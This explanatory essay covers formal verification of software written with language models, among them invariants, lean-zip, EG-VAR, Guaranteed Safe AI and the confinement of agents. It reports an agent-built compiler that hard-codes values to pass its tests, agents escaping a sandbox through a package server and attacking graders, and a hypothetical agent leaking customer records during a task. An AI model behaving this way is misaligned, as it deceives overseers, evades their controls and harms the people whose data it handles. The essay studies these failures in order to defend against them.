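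Most developers accept a program because it passes its tests, and each test covers one run. Suppose a program stores incoming bytes in a buffer with ten places, numbered 0 to 9. A counter *i* starts at 0. If *i* is less than 10 when a byte arrives, the program writes the byte to place *i* and adds 1 to *i*. Otherwise, it discards the byte and resets *i* to 0. To be safe, the program must never write outside the buffer.

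A careless version checks whether *i* is at most 10, so it writes the eleventh byte to place 10, which is outside the buffer. If every test message has ten bytes or fewer, both versions pass. Kang and Kim cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Testing every case is impractical because a program with only 300 bits of memory can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states.

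A proof can cover every run by using an *invariant*, a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. In the example, the invariant is that *i* is between 0 and 10. It holds at the start, when *i* is 0. A step from any value below 10 gives at most 10, and a step from 10 gives 0, so every step preserves it. By induction, checking the start and a single step is enough to show that the invariant holds after any number of steps and for any sequence of bytes. The program writes only when *i* is below 10, so it always writes inside the buffer. The careless version fails because a step from 10 gives 11.

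No program can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but the limits on provability described earlier still allow a proof that a particular program is safe. If the search for an invariant fails, the program may still be safe.

A proposer can suggest invariants for a checker to confirm. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) describes Veil, a Lean-based tool for verifying protocols that let several computers cooperate. Veil returns either a full proof or an example run that breaks the required property. For simpler protocols, Claude Code can find most of the extra invariants needed for the proof within minutes.

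Tests can also be gamed. In two weeks, Anthropic's agents built a 100,000-line C compiler that could boot Linux, but de Moura reports that it hard-codes values to pass its test suite. He thinks tests on randomly generated inputs would probably have caught this, but argues that a sufficiently adversarial system can fit itself to any fixed testing strategy. He says a proof cannot be gamed. If the checker is sound, a proof does guarantee the property proved, but that property may be too weak.

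### The falling cost of proof

The best-known programs with such proofs are seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler for the C language. These proofs used to take so much work that few other programs have them. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer's blog post, reports that the seL4 team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. The team wrote more than 20 times as many lines of proof as of C.

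The blogger tried the same kind of work with language models on a Zstandard decompressor written in Lean. One of its functions builds a decoding table from the symbol frequencies in a file. The Zstandard specification supplies three sample tables for testing. Several language models could prove four properties of every table the function returns, in about 20 minutes and for a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. One property is that, for each symbol in use, every state the decoder might need next can be reached from exactly one of that symbol's states. The models had to change the function to make the proof easier.

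The three sample tables are still useful because they would probably expose two faults that the theorem allows. The theorem covers only the cases where the function returns a table, so a function that always failed would satisfy it. It also fixes how many states each symbol has but not which ones, so a decoder could arrange them differently from the standard and decode real files incorrectly.

### lean-zip

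In a better-known experiment, Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude convert zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, to Lean with little human guidance. According to de Moura, Claude wrote a readable Lean version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. A faster version, with a proof that it is equivalent to the first, was still in progress in February 2026.

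The main theorem about this program, lean-zip, is that compressing any data under 1 GB and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level. The size limit came from how Claude built the proof, not from the compression format. In the version Lean (2026) presented in June, the caller chooses a maximum output size instead. Senjak (2018) had already proved in Coq that a compressor and decompressor for Deflate, the format at zlib's core, are inverse to each other, so what was new was that a general-purpose model wrote the proof.

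The main theorem does not require the compressed data to be smaller or readable by other programs, so two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. It also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker would send other files. The zlib tests and Claude's other theorems cover some of these gaps.

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug in Lean's kernel, tested how well lean-zip would resist an attacker. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, he explains that he removed the theorems and documentation because the Claude agent doing the testing might have given up early if it knew the code had proofs. The agent used *fuzzing*, which runs a program on many altered inputs and looks for crashes. In about 19 hours, 16 parallel fuzzers ran the code nearly 106 million times. They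 found no memory errors in the verified code but did find two faults outside it.

One fault was in lean-zip's archive reader, which no theorem covered. A ZIP file's header records the size of its contents, and the reader requested that much memory without checking the number against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file whose header listed a size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The other fault was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requested 24 + *n* bytes of memory, but the sum wraps around when it reaches 2⁶⁴. With *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, it requested only 23 bytes and could then write past the end of that memory. When Gopinathan wrote, every version of Lean 4 had this fault and a fix was awaiting approval. A proof about lean-zip's functions could not reveal it, because the proof assumes that the runtime works correctly.

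Gopinathan compares this with an earlier study of CompCert that found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation stages. Despite long use and testing, the C version of zlib had a function that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer, according to the change notes in *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*. The fault affected versions 1.2.8 to 1.3.2.

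The evidence for the round-trip theorem is its proof, and I would not treat the fuzzing as strong support for it. Lean's ordinary safeguards against bad memory access probably explain much of the clean result. Fuzzers that look for crashes could also miss a decompressor that returned the wrong data without crashing.

### Where the risk goes

Kang and Kim list four conditions that have to hold before a safety proof shows that a deployed system is safe:

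- The verifier is sound, so whatever it accepts is a proof.
- The theory in which the proof takes place is consistent.
- The definitions are adequate, so the formal property is what people mean by "safe".
- The model is adequate, so the deployed system can do nothing that the model cannot.

Lean's kernel bugs violated the first condition. The consistency condition is easier to accept. Suppose a theory proves that a program is safe, but some input makes the program violate the safety requirement after, say, 500 steps. A theory with enough arithmetic can also prove what happens in those 500 steps, so it proves both that the program is safe and that it is not, which makes the theory inconsistent. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic therefore cannot prove a false safety claim of this form. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, such a theory cannot prove its own consistency, so we still have to assume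 it. But every proof in the theory relies on that same assumption, which logicians have studied for about a century. Without these proofs, each new program would need its own untested assumption.

A specification fails when it omits something that matters. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library that must take the same time whatever the secret key is, so that an eavesdropper can't learn anything about the key from the timing. Ordinary tests would miss a small variation in timing, as would a proof that the library returns the right output, so exposing it would take a proof about timing.

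The fourth condition has no counterpart in pure mathematics. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a sandbox through the server that supplied them with software packages. Kang and Kim explain that the sandbox's tests treated this server as a way to fetch packages, but agents could also make it send requests to other machines. A proof that nothing could escape the sandbox as modelled would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape. Attackers have every reason to look for differences between the model and the running system, so developers have to keep comparing the two.

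### Claims about data

A question about a table of figures is somewhat like a theorem, because the answer should follow from the table. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes EG-VAR, a system that uses Lean to check that it does. Given a question such as which US state has the highest rate of HIV infection, a language model translates it into a Lean statement with a blank for the answer. The model then requests lookups and calculations on the table, and ordinary software carries them out and adds each result to the Lean file as an axiom. The model fills in the answer and writes a proof from those axioms. If Lean's kernel accepts the proof, the system labels the answer "verified". If the model cannot produce an acceptable proof, the system declines to answer.

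The earlier sections said that a pipeline for mathematics should reject any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. Nobody can prove from those axioms what a table contains, so EG-VAR allows others but controls where they come from. Only the software that reads the table can add axioms about its contents. Other axioms, called *lifts*, connect cells with facts about the world. For example, a lift might allow the step from "this row has the largest number in the rate column" to "Alabama has the highest rate". A reviewer has to approve the lifts once for each table. Anyone can later recheck an answer in Lean without running the model.

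Ren tested the system on 120 unambiguous questions about tables. It answered all 120 correctly, compared with 114 for the same Claude model using the same tools without Lean, and 107 for the model without tools. But EG-VAR started from formal statements that a separate pipeline of language models had prepared. When the model had to translate the questions itself, the results were less impressive:

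| Outcome on 120 questions | Claude Sonnet | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| Wrong translation of the question | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Ambiguous question | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Error in the benchmark's own answer | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| No answer | 6.7% | 5.0% |

Sonnet's 3.3% is four questions, compared with six wrong answers when it used the tools without Lean, and EG-VAR left eight questions unanswered. This is a modest gain on ordinary questions. The benefit was clearer when Ren altered tables to contradict what the model had learned in training, for example by lowering Mont Blanc to 4,500 metres so that Monte Rosa was higher. EG-VAR followed the table in all 20 questions in each test. Sonnet with tools sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead, and followed the table in 16 of 20 questions in one test and 18 in the other. A smaller Claude model with the same tools scored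 20 in both, so a perfect score did not require Lean.

Lean checks the inference, but the answer's correctness still depends on the table, the lifts, the software that reads the data and the translation of the question. If the table gave cases per 100,000 people for most states but total cases for one, the kernel would accept a valid proof that names the wrong state. Ren excludes corrupted data, wrong lifts and unfaithful translations from the guarantee. "Verified" therefore means that the answer follows from this table under a particular reading of it.

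### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems in the physical world. It calls a system "guaranteed safe" if the system has a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification within the model. The guarantee may be absolute or a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation.

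The world model may also be incomplete, as long as it allows for every condition the system will actually meet. If a drone will never meet winds above 40 km/h, a proof that it stays on course in any wind up to 60 km/h covers every real flight, even if the model cannot predict the weather. A model that allows winds of 300 km/h also includes every real flight, but it is useless because no drone could stay on course in such winds.

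Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's authors, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which names Andrew Dickson's essay on the limits of formal verification and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive written or recorded critiques. Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while nobody has a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology. He gives the example of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to verify its design, but this did not guarantee that its transistors would be free of defects or that the landing would succeed.

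Dickson also attacks one of the proposal's examples, a guarantee that the risk of harm from a synthesised DNA sequence stays below a set limit. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the whole human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likens the demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a suitably cautious model of human psychology, which a guarantee against manipulation would presumably need.

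A bound on probability would satisfy the 2024 definition, so it requires less than the zero failure rates that Dickson thinks most advocates of the approach are promising. The definition also requires only a model that includes everything relevant to the specification, not a perfect simulation.

This reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the dispute depends on whether a model can be conservative enough to cover what can actually happen and still precise enough for a checker to approve useful actions. Engineers can probably build such a model for a drone in the wind. For DNA, a conservative model would have to classify almost any unfamiliar sequence as potentially dangerous, and a synthesiser that refused all of them would be safe but of little use for research. A more precise model would have to predict which sequences are harmless, and Dickson's objection applies to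 that prediction. A bound on the probability has the same weakness, because it is only as good as the model used to calculate it.

Both sides have more hope for software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified programs, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Another commenter on Ammann's post, who dismissed most of the wider plan as undeveloped, thought AI could be a real help with software security.

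Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British government research agency ARIA that has moved in the same direction. In an interview published in November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that the programme had dropped one planned strand of research and widened its work on tools from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents whose actions people can audit. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the new focus on tools and cybersecurity to the rapid advance of AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* argues that people's ability to verify software has not kept pace with how fast AI agents write it. The programme is now closer to the area where exact specifications and checks that take little compute already exist.

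### Side effects before the check

In all of these cases, a check determines whether people should rely on a result, but it does not control what the proposer does while producing it. This mattered little for AlphaProof, whose network could only suggest tactics for Lean to run. But an agent with tools can change files, run commands and send messages while working on its answer.

Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a slow database query and accepts the new query if a proof shows that it always returns the same results as the old one. The agent copies the customer records to an outside server, experiments there and returns a faster query with a valid proof. But the agent has leaked the records, and no check of the query could reveal that.

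Rejecting a bad answer does not undo damage done while producing it, either. In the opening section, a poor proposer was acceptable because a failed attempt only used up computation. If one attempt in 1,000 does lasting damage, a million attempts will do it about 1,000 times, whether or not the checker later rejects them. Agents may also attack the checker, as agents under test did to their graders in July 2026.

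Developers therefore have to confine the agent as well as check its output. One way is a *monitor*, a program that inspects each action and blocks those that break a rule. Kang and Kim warn that a monitor can block only the actions that pass through it, so its safety depends on the agent having no other route. If there are few possible routes, someone can list and check them all. Otherwise developers need a proof that no other route exists, and Kang and Kim recommend building systems with this proof before deployment instead of adding it later. A proof in the style of seL4 could cover the confining software, even when nobody can specify what the agent itself should do.

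Another way is to treat each action as a candidate. An agent can alter a copy of a database, a checker can inspect the copy, and the system can apply the change only if it passes. This restores the condition that candidates do no harm before they are checked, but many actions, such as emailing a customer, have effects that cannot be tested safely in advance.

A rule such as "send no email outside the company" is easy to enforce, but "send no misleading email" has no exact test, and "organise a good conference" is not a specification. For such tasks, a developer can limit the agent's tools and require a person's approval for actions that cannot be undone. Within those limits, the agent has to judge whether an action might do damage and whether to stop and ask. This includes judging its own reliability, which AlphaProof did not have to do because Lean checked each tactic.
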